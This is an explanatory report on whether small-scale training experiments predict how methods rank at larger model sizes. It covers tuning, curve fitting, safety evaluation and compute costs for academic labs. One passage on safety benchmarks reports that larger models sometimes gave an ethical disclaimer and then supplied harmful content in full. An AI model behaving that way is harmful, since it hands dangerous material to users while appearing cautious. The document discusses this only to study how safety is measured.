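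### Crossovers that small experiments missed

Xiao had trained enough models to test whether small runs could predict the unexplained crossover, in which a package including gradient normalization helped small models and harmed large ones. He fitted a power law with an asymptote to five runs of each method at up to 40 exaflops (one exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations). The fitted curves crossed between 4,000 and 5,000 exaflops, but the measured curves crossed between 200 and 300. A developer with a budget of 1,000 exaflops who relied on the fits would have chosen the wrong method.

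The fits correctly predicted that a crossover would occur, and each matched its own method's losses for a while. The package's losses departed from the forecast at about 300 exaflops, 7.5 times the largest run used in the fits, and its competitor's at about 1,000 exaflops, 25 times that run. Small errors in the curves were enough to misplace the crossover by a factor of 13 to 25.

Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, found reversals over a much narrower range of sizes. They had 100 million tokens of specialized text and asked how many times a model should read it. This text always made up 80% of the training data, so every extra pass also added general web text and lengthened the run. For text derived from Wikipedia, the final losses on unseen text were:

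| Model size | 24 passes | 36 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 35M | 3.005 | 2.941 |
| 80M | 2.905 | 3.044 |

The standard deviation between seeds was below 0.01 in every case, so chance can't explain the reversal. On a collection of mathematics and code, 16 passes beat 8 by only 0.007 at 50 million parameters. At 80 million, 8 passes won by 0.104, and at 520 million they won by about 0.5 and did better in all twelve pairs of runs.

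Wang and Kanamori give the condition for such a reversal. If option B's loss is lower than option A's by m on the small model, and their losses change by δ_B and δ_A between the small model and the large one, the ranking reverses when δ_B − δ_A > m. Repeating the small experiment improves only the estimate of m. To estimate δ_A and δ_B, the researcher needs to run the experiment at a second model size.

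Wang and Kanamori used their curves to draw up a shortlist rather than predict a single winner. At 35, 50 and 80 million parameters, they measured how far each of seven repetition counts fell short of the best one. They extrapolated each gap linearly in the logarithm of model size and kept the three counts with the lowest predicted gaps. At 520 million parameters, the shortlists included the best of the seven counts for both medical papers and court decisions. The three counts that did best at 80 million parameters did not include it in either case, and even with the best of those three, the loss was 0.213 higher than the best count's on the medical text and 0.658 higher on the legal text.

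Here, curves over several sizes clearly did better than a ranking at one size. But all the models used the same learning rate and weight decay, so some of the reversals may have occurred because those settings suited the larger models less well. Wang and Kanamori also cite a study with a fixed number of tokens per parameter, in which the best number of passes rose slightly with model size. Over a similar range of sizes, a formula in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026), fitted to models with 200 million parameters, correctly predicted how the best mixture of data sources shifts at 700 million.

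### How uneven tuning creates a false crossover

Two methods can seem to swap ranks when only the quality of their settings has changed. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured how much tuning a scaling curve requires in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They trained models with randomly chosen settings, fitted curves to the best runs at 4 to 34 million parameters, and tested the forecasts on models of up to 268 million. With 4 settings per model size, no regular curve was visible, and with 16 the results were still too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64, a curve appeared but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it extrapolated accurately.

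Small models were the most sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random settings gave a loss within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. These shares determine the chance that a random search finds at least one such setting:

| Settings tried | 4M parameters | 134M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 73% |
| 16 | 73% | over 99% |
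| 64 | over 99% | over 99% |

A search over four settings will therefore usually succeed on the larger model and fail on the smaller one. If one method is harder to tune than the other, this can reverse their apparent order. Suppose a new method's best possible loss is 0.02 below the baseline's at every size, and call the distance between a method's best run and its best possible loss its tuning error:

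| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| True lead of the new method | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Tuning error of the new method | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Tuning error of the baseline | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| Measured lead of the new method | −0.05 | 0.015 |

The experimenter would report a crossover, although the new method is better at both sizes.

Reusing a small model's settings on larger models produces the opposite error, because the settings become further from optimal as size grows. In another of Xiao's crossovers, a recipe with constant weight decay, tuned on a network of width 512, won on small models and lost on large ones. The larger models trained for more steps, so the same weight decay shrank their parameters too much.

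A comparison can also be unfair even when both options use the same settings. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 125 million parameters on a popular web dataset and on a version with more of the repeated text removed. At this size, the original dataset gave better results at one learning rate, and the version with less repetition gave better results at a slightly higher one.

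They then compared 23 datasets, tuning the large models separately for each. When the small models used standard learning rates, the rank correlation between the small and large models' dataset rankings was below 0.75. It rose above 0.92 when the small models used very low learning rates. With very small training steps, the loss depends mainly on how closely the training text matches the test text, whereas larger steps add effects that differ between datasets. Very low learning rates suit comparisons of data, but probably not comparisons of training methods, where researchers also want to know how the methods behave at normal learning rates.

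Wang and colleagues object that *DataDecide* used the same settings for all datasets at each size. The 80% figure therefore measures how well small comparisons predict large ones when neither is tuned separately for each dataset. A developer who tunes the final run for the chosen dataset may have a different success rate.

### Why long forecasts end up comparing asymptotes

The method with the lower asymptote eventually wins, so a forecast far beyond the data is mostly a comparison of the two asymptotes, and small experiments provide the least information about those. For example, the curves 2 + C^(−0.2) and 1.9 + 1.1·C^(−0.172) differ by less than 0.01 between C = 1 and C = 100, but by 0.06 at C = 10⁶, and the gap approaches 0.1 as C grows. Noisy measurements of a single method could fit either curve, and which one is chosen could change which of two methods appears to win.

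Lourie and colleagues fitted curves to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed near the data, but their asymptotes varied widely. The same problem affected a comparison of two Transformer designs, pre-norm and post-norm, which differ in where they rescale the network's internal numbers. Lourie and colleagues first fitted curves at 4 and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million, then combined all three sizes for the comparison.

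Pre-norm did better than post-norm over the measured range. The fitted curves implied that post-norm would overtake it at some larger size if each design had its own asymptote, but not if they shared one. Both assumptions predicted the held-out size about equally well, so it wasn't clear from the data which was right. Lourie and colleagues favour pre-norm because it did better at sizes close to those measured and was easier to tune.

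The choice of formula adds another error. *Skaling* (2026) fitted the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues used to runs with less compute, and its predictions for 112 high-compute runs were off by about 2.3% on average. A new formula reduced the error to 0.6%. At a loss of 3, an error of 2.3% is about 0.07, six times Muon's lead over NAdamW after 21 billion tokens. Part of the error cancels if the formula is off in the same direction for both methods, but a researcher can't assume that it will be.

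### A procedure for comparing two methods

These results suggest the following design for a multi-scale comparison:

1. Fix the outcome measure before training starts, including the scoring rule and whether the gap will be in percentage points, odds or compute. Li's ranking of preference methods changed when the rule for accepting an answer changed.
2. Choose a few widely spaced model sizes. The precision of a fitted slope grows with the logarithmic range, so three sizes spanning a factor of 32 determine it five times as precisely as three spanning a factor of 2.
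3. Tune both methods at every size, with the most trials on the smallest models, and check whether further trials still improve either method.
4. Repeat the final runs with several seeds, using the same seeds for both methods.
5. Fit the curves on the smaller sizes only, and publish the formula, the fitting method and the measurements. Of 51 scaling-law papers surveyed in *(Mis)Fitting*, 28 described how they fitted their curves and 19 provided the code.
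6. Write down the predicted gap at the largest size, then train both methods there and compare.
7. Report an interval for the gap at every size and for the forecast. If an interval includes zero, the ranking at that size is undecided.
8. Make no claim far beyond the data. A successful test on a model four times larger supports a forecast over perhaps another factor of four, but not over a factor of a hundred.

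Equal numbers of trials don't guarantee equally good tuning. According to Lourie and colleagues, the tuning error falls roughly as M^(−2/γ), where M is the number of random trials and γ is the effective number of settings that matter. Quadrupling the number of trials divides the error by 16 if γ is 1, but only by 2 if γ is 4. A method with more settings that matter therefore needs more trials for a fair comparison.

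Three seeds are better than one but still give wide intervals. If s is the standard deviation of the gap between paired runs, the usual 95% interval for the average gap extends about 2.5s to either side with three pairs and 1.05s with six. In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, Zhao and Ren (2026) also recommend repeated seeds and held-out sizes. They advise checking the fit's errors for a trend, which can reveal that the slope or the asymptote is changing.

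The eighth step also requires trying different assumptions. If the predicted winner changes when the researcher switches formulas or lets the methods share an asymptote, the data don't support predicting one. A shortlist like Wang and Kanamori's is then more useful, provided the developer can test a few options at the target size.

### From pretraining loss to safety outcomes

The lessons about noise, tuning and extrapolation apply to any outcome, but the 80% figure and the fitted formulas may not carry over to safety. Pretraining loss, an average over many tokens, falls smoothly as models grow, but even performance on ordinary tasks is less regular. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks and found that performance improved predictably with falling loss on only 18 (39%). On the others, performance worsened, changed direction,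 jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend.

Safety does not always improve with scale. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), Google's Gemma-3 models gave unsafe answers 6.2% of the time at 1 billion parameters, 8.6% at 4 billion, 15.6% at 12 billion and 14.5% at 27 billion. The larger models sometimes began with an ethical disclaimer and then gave the harmful content in full.

Whether larger models behave more safely can also depend on the test. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compares 11 models after reinforcement learning in three simulated environments. In one, which imitates therapy conversations, larger models were less prone to harmful exploitation, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. In the other two, which involve advice on actions and political questions, larger models were more prone to it, with correlations of +0.81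 and +0.72. A safety curve from one environment is therefore poor evidence about the curve in another.

However, these results concern how much harm models do, and two safety methods can keep the same ranking while the amount of harm varies. *ThinkSafe* (2026) trains reasoning models on safety data they generate themselves. Of the methods tested, this gave the best balance of safety and reasoning on Qwen3 models with both 14 and 32 billion parameters. It lowered average harmfulness by about 14 points on each, from 17.4 to 3.0 on the smaller model and from 19.7 to 5.6 on the larger. The staged method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* also beat standard DPO at all three sizes tested.

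Automatic judges add errors that pretraining loss doesn't have. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 answers from attacked models that an automatic judge had marked as harmful, and considered only 1,437 of them harmful. On a balanced sample of these answers, four other judges did little better than chance. The sample leaves out most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the result understates the judges' accuracy on all answers. But a reported attack success rate counts the answers that a judge marks as harmful.

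A judge's false alarms can produce an apparent scaling curve when an attack makes repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers, a model that never gives a harmful one will seem to have an attack success rate of 9.5% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest reported success rate on one model, but the lowest after correction for false alarms.

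A judge's errors can differ between two methods because of style as well as incoherence. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of answers could raise the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. In *Style Over Substance* (2026), the safety ranking of models on a standard set of jailbreak answers changed with the choice of judge, and random sampling alone made it unstable. Researchers who follow the procedure should therefore have people check a sample of answers from both methods at every size.

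Attackers can adapt to a defence, so a correct forecast of the gap between two defences at a held-out model size doesn't show that the gap persists under a different attack. The attack also needs tuning at every size, because one that works on small models may fail on a large model and make both defences look strong.

Safety researchers could reduce some of the noise by measuring the probability a model assigns to a fixed harmful answer, much as Magnusson and colleagues did with correct answers. This measure changes gradually and needs no judge. But a model can assign that answer a low probability and still express the same harmful content in other words, so researchers would need to check the measure against human ratings.

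Nobody appears to have measured decision accuracy for safety methods. Ranking two such methods at a single model size is probably better than guessing, but 80% is not a sound estimate of how often that ranking will hold at larger scale. Measuring the true figure would require a collection like *DataDecide* for safety methods, with each method tuned at every size and tested against several attacks.

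## What multi-scale comparisons cost and what an academic lab can afford

A study that compares methods at several scales can cost less than $1,000 or more than $1 million. The table lists the costs of three such studies at $3 per GPU-hour, the rate Li assumed for one H100, an Nvidia processor widely used to train models. The last column shows how long each study would take a lab with four GPUs running continuously.

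| Study | GPU-hours | Cost | Time on four GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning methods, about 240 runs | 235 | $705 | 2.4 days |
| Robust image classifiers, 320 models | over 10,000 | over $30,000 | over 3 months |
| Reinforcement-learning recipes | over 400,000 | over $1.2 million | over 11 years |

The first row is Li's comparison of preference optimization with other methods, the second is from Debenedetti and colleagues, and the third is from Khatri and colleagues. The dollar figures are only roughly comparable because the chips differ. Khatri and colleagues used GB200s, which are faster than H100s and cost more to rent.

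Most of the difference comes from the length of a single run. Li's runs took about an hour each on average and the image classifiers about 31 hours, while each of the longer recipe tests in the reinforcement-learning study took 16,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues write that relying on large experiments sidelines most academics, and they developed their curves partly to reduce that reliance. But they usually start fitting a curve only after about 1,500 GPU-hours, which would take a lab with four GPUs 16 days. They used 8,000 GPU-hours of data to forecast the rest of a 16,000-GPU-hour run, and the same lab would need 83 days to collect that much.

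Methods that act during pretraining add another expense because every version needs a model trained from scratch. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of its peak, each of O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models would take about 16,000 GPU-hours, or $48,000, to train. The largest model in Rathi and Radford's filtering study would take only about 270 GPU-hours, or $810, if it saw 20 tokens per parameter.

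### The price of extra sizes

Adding smaller models to a comparison costs surprisingly little. In compute-optimal pretraining, the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters N, so compute grows as N². Models a half, a quarter and an eighth the size of the largest therefore add

1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 ≈ 0.33,

or 33% of the largest model's compute. Even an endless series of further halvings would add no more than a third.

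In fine-tuning, every model usually sees the same data, so compute grows only in proportion to N. Adding models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to a run at 7 billion therefore increases compute by (0.5 + 1.5 + 3)/7, or 71%. In Li's timings, the smaller models added only about 10%, because DPO took 4, 20 and 13 minutes at the three smaller sizes and about 360 minutes at 7 billion parameters. The largest model took 28 times as long as the one with 3 billion parameters, which model size can't explain, so another lab's figure could be much closer to 71%.

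Extending a curve upward is far more expensive than extending it downward. Doubling the size of the largest model requires a new run with four times the compute in pretraining, or twice the compute in fine-tuning. A lab may therefore be unable to afford even one point above its largest model, though it can easily afford to check whether the gap between methods was already changing at smaller sizes.

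### A costed example

A lab might want to compare a new preference-optimization method with DPO on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. This example assumes that both methods take as long as DPO did in Li's study. For each method at each size, the lab tries 12 combinations of settings, then trains three new models with the best one. It runs a standard test on all 120 models, which takes 15 minutes per model, within the 5 to 30 minutes Li needed.

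Finally, the lab attacks the 24 final models on 200 harmful requests with a search that uses the model's gradients. If the search takes 500 steps and tries 512 candidate texts of 100 tokens at each step, the model processes 25.6 million tokens per request. At two operations per parameter per token, each request takes 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations for the largest model, or about 15 minutes on an H100.

| Item | GPU-hours | Cost |
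|---|---|---|
| One run per method at 7B | 12 | $36 |
| One run per method at each smaller size | 1.2 | $4 |
| Eleven more settings per method and size | 146 | $437 |
| Three fresh runs per method and size | 40 | $119 |
| Standard tests | 30 | $90 |
| Gradient attack on the final models | 512 | $1,536 |
| Total | 741 | $2,222 |

Without tuning, repetition or attacks, the three extra sizes would add only $4. These three precautions and the standard tests account for nearly all of the final bill, which is about 60 times the cost of the two runs at 7 billion parameters. Taking the same precautions at 7 billion parameters alone would cost $1,459, so extending a careful comparison from one size to four raises its cost by about half.

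The cost also depends on the number and kind of methods. Comparing eight methods in this way would take about 2,960 GPU-hours, or $8,900. In Li's study, nine reinforcement-learning runs on the smallest model took 54 GPU-hours, almost as many as ten runs of other methods at 7 billion parameters (58).

In adversarial training, each attack step takes about as much compute as a parameter update, so ten steps per update multiply training compute by about 11. In the example, this would raise the training time from 198 to about 2,180 GPU-hours. Testing can also strain a large compute budget. Debenedetti and colleagues decided that their standard set of four attacks took too much compute to run during training, so they monitored their models with a single attack on part of the test images.

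The total excludes the model that judges the answers and the researchers' time. Hiring people to attack the models would cost far more than the GPUs. Ganguli and colleagues paid their crowdworkers at least $1.54 per attempt, and at that rate a thousand attempts on each of the 24 final models would cost about $37,000.

The lab can save most easily on tuning the largest model, which accounts for 144 of the 159 GPU-hours in the first three rows. If the lab used the smaller models to narrow the choice and tested only three settings at 7 billion parameters, it would save 108 GPU-hours. But the best settings may differ for the larger model, as Gorbatovski and colleagues found for DPO's β.

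### What academics can use

Academic AI researchers can typically use about four GPUs at a time, according to a 2024 survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026). In that survey, 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of four GPUs for papers accepted at eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024, including papers from industry. The mean was 46 because a few projects used very many.

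The median project in their author survey lasted 123 days. Four GPUs running throughout would supply about 11,800 GPU-hours, 16 times as much as the example needs. This total is barely enough for the 320 image classifiers and too little for even one model like those of O'Brien and colleagues.

Real projects have less time than this, because students share GPUs and much of the work goes into experiments that are never published. Hao and colleagues could compare published GPU counts with authors' reports for 140 papers. In 46% of them, the authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated, and in 15% they had used fewer. Only about one paper in six stated the number at all, so published papers are a poor guide to how much compute a comparison needs.

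Averages also hide large differences between institutions. The University of Chicago's *AI Cluster*, which serves its computer science researchers, had 158 GPUs in May 2026, of which only 14 were H100s. Harvard's Kempner Institute is expanding to 1,144 GPUs, including 384 H100s and 424 of the newer H200s. According to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025), Australian universities average 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users of their research computing systems, or about one for every three users, though many of those users don't train models.

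Public machines can fill part of the gap. In the United States, the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) connected about 900 research teams and educators with computing and other resources in its first two and a half years. In September 2026, the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million over five years for a center to run the pilot's permanent successor (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The money pays for coordination, a portal and user support, while public and private partners provide the computing.

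An older federal program, ACCESS, offers both large allocations of computing time and small ones that are approved quickly, but its current award ends in 2027. Allen and Taufer found that the most research-intensive universities used about three quarters of the computing time on the national systems between 2014 and 2023. Public machines have therefore mostly served universities that already had more resources.

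British researchers can get enough compute for a fine-tuning study fairly easily. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a call from the national research funder, offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months and lists benchmarking algorithms as one of its purposes. That is enough to run the example 13 times. Spread evenly over three months, it equals fewer than five GPUs, so a lab that already has four would benefit mainly from running many jobs at once on better chips. There are also grants of 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours, but according to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*, these are tied to priority areas such as nuclear fusion, medical research and AI-driven discovery, so a study of refusal training may not qualify.

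In Europe, small companies can get up to 50,000 GPU-hours within four working days, according to the supercomputing center LUMI. Academics apply through a separate science call. EuroHPC JU, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers, warns that high demand may limit the availability of some machines under that call.

Some funders support safety research directly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made grants of £50,000 to £1 million in 2025 through its Alignment Project, which can also provide cloud computing. Even the smallest grant would pay for the example more than 20 times. CIFAR, the project's Canadian partner, announced up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, runs a free cluster of 256 A100 GPUs for safety researchers, but it restricts who can apply and at one point accepted no applications, according to a notice on its form, *Applications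 for CAIS Compute Cluster*.

A lab with enough GPUs could still lack people or data. In an older survey of over 400 AI researchers by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, more respondents named talent than compute as a limit on the projects they chose. They also rejected projects for lack of data more often than for lack of compute. Setting up, monitoring and checking all 120 training runs in the example may take a small group longer than the computing itself.

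### Cheaper designs and what they give up

A lab can avoid the cost of pretraining by using public model families. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would take about 58,000 GPU-hours, or $175,000, but several sizes of Pythia or Qwen can be downloaded for free. However, the lab can't control how these models differ, such as in their earlier safety training. It also can't use them to test methods that change pretraining, such as data filtering.

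Some developers release checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) used checkpoint data from 485 models to estimate more than 1,000 scaling curves. Including intermediate checkpoints made the forecasts much more accurate, and about the first third of a run was generally enough to estimate its final loss.

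They also borrowed constants for the effect of model size from another model family, so the new family needed only one training run. For OLMo, checkpoints from models with 1 billion parameters predicted the loss at 7 billion to within 1%. The method failed badly for OPT, where the forecast for 175 billion parameters was off by 37% when based on a model with 8.7 billion and by 15% when based on one with 30 billion.

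Such forecasts work better for large differences between methods than for small ones. Choshen and colleagues estimate that researchers can typically get the error down to about 4% at best, and random variation between runs can be almost as large. At a loss of 3, a 4% error is 0.12, nearly twice the widest gap between the three optimizers that Wen and colleagues compared at 130 million parameters. Some of the error may cancel if the lab forecasts both methods in the same way. But two optimizers can also rank in the wrong order at checkpoints taken while the learning rate is still falling.

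LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, mainly saves memory. Ordinary training with AdamW needs roughly 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimizer state. That is 112 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters, more than an H100's 80. With LoRA, the original weights take only about 14 gigabytes. LoRA saves less compute, around a third, because the error signal still has to pass back through the whole network.

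Li's main comparison switched to LoRA at 7 billion parameters because the available hardware could not handle full training at that size. Using LoRA at every size would keep its effect from being confused with the effect of size, but the conclusion would then apply only to LoRA training.

Very small models allow much more thorough tuning. According to Lourie and colleagues, one pretraining run with 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. Their comparison of two Transformer designs used 1,535 runs at those three smaller sizes, which together took as much compute as 4.6 runs at 1 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter and the efficiency assumed above, this is about 385 GPU-hours, though small models rarely use a GPU that efficiently.

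This design has limited use in safety research. A model with 4 million parameters can't hold a conversation, so researchers can't use it to test whether a method makes a chat model refuse harmful requests. Lourie and colleagues also restrict their approach to changes in the model, because loss is a reliable guide to ability only while the training data stay the same. That rules out data filters and new preference datasets. Tiny models are more useful for simple classification tasks, such as Howe and colleagues' spam detection.

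Several labs could also split the work of producing a scaling curve. If each lab trains models of only one size, differences between labs can be mistaken for effects of scale, so every lab should train models with both methods at its own size and report the difference in results. Differences in hardware or software then affect both methods and partly cancel. The labs still need to use the same data, tuning procedure and judge, and to publish enough detail to combine their results.

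A lab can also ask a partner with more GPUs to confirm its forecast on a larger model. This requires at least two runs, one per method, and preferably some tuning. If fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters takes ten times as long as fine-tuning one with 7 billion, trying three settings for each method takes 360 GPU-hours, or about $1,100. Running the gradient attack from the example on the best model for each method takes about 1,000 more GPU-hours, or $3,000. With one model per method, the partner can confirm a large gap between the methods but not a small one. The lab also becomes dependent on a company that may have an interest in the outcome, so the two should agree beforehand to publish the result either way.

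### Should reviewers demand curves?

Reviewers could reject any paper on a new safety method that lacks curves for the method and its baseline. This rule would shift costs from those who use research to those who produce it. Extending the example from one size to four costs $763. A developer who tries a method that fails at large scale can lose far more, since a single run of 16,000 GPU-hours costs $48,000 at the same rate, enough to extend about 63 such comparisons. Academic labs pay for these checks, but large developers get much of the benefit, so labs will probably do too few of them unless someone requires or funds them.

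A developer who retests a published method at full size loses only the cost of that test. The greater danger is that someone relies on a defence without retesting it, perhaps because the attacks needed for the test are expensive. Li advises practitioners to validate methods at the scale where they will use them, which developers of large models can do but few academic labs can.

The strongest objection to a general rule requiring scaling curves is that it would affect small groups most. Hao and colleagues found that researchers with more GPUs already have higher acceptance rates at the eight conferences, although reputation and other institutional advantages may explain part of this. The rule would probably widen the gap, especially for pretraining methods.

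A strict rule requiring scaling curves could cost the field valuable work. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examines 13,921 papers on language processing and finds that reported GPU capability is far more concentrated than citations or awards. GPU capability also added little to explaining which papers became influential. Many influential papers therefore come from groups with modest hardware. But citations don't show whether a result holds in larger models, so the study suggests what such a rule might exclude without establishing whether curves are necessary.

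If reviewers counted only the number of model sizes, the evidence could even get worse. A lab with just enough money for the careful comparison at 7 billion parameters would have about a third less than it needs to take the same precautions at four sizes. To satisfy reviewers, it would have to cut tuning, repetition or attacks, and four poorly tuned comparisons can be less informative than one well-tuned comparison. Li covered four sizes for $705 partly by using fixed settings for every method, which is also why SimPO's move from last to first is so hard to interpret.

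Requiring curves for every idea would also slow the search for good ones. A lab with twenty new preference methods could tune and test each at 1.5 billion parameters for about 140 GPU-hours in total, then draw curves for the best two and DPO for another 1,110. Drawing curves for all twenty and DPO would take 7,780 GPU-hours. Screening would, however, discard any method whose advantage appears only in larger models. The lab could reduce that risk with a modest amount of extra compute by also drawing curves for a few low-ranked methods that differ most from the others.

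The least demanding option is for researchers to limit their claims to the scales they tested. The abstract would give the model sizes, training budget and attacks, and claim an improvement only within that range. This requires no extra experiments, so it doesn't exclude labs with small budgets. But developers still wouldn't know how the method would perform on a larger model, and readers may generalize anyway.

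Reviewers could ask for results at a second, smaller model size, which would give some information about the trend at little expense. In the example, adding only the model with 1.5 billion parameters raises the cost of the careful comparison by 17%, or about $245. Two sizes can't establish a curve, but readers should be cautious if the gap between methods halves from the smaller model to the larger one. Reviewers could demand full curves only from papers that recommend a method for models much larger than those tested, and ask for less when each point requires new pretraining.

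Reviewers can also ask for what others need to extend the comparison, such as code, final models, GPU-hours and the number of settings tried for each method. Hao and colleagues found that conferences whose checklists require computing details tend to get more of them, so such requests can work. Funders could then pay for larger runs of the most promising methods. At the price of $4,100 per test given above, one confirming test at 70 billion parameters for each of ten methods a year would cost about $41,000, less than one 16,000-hour run.
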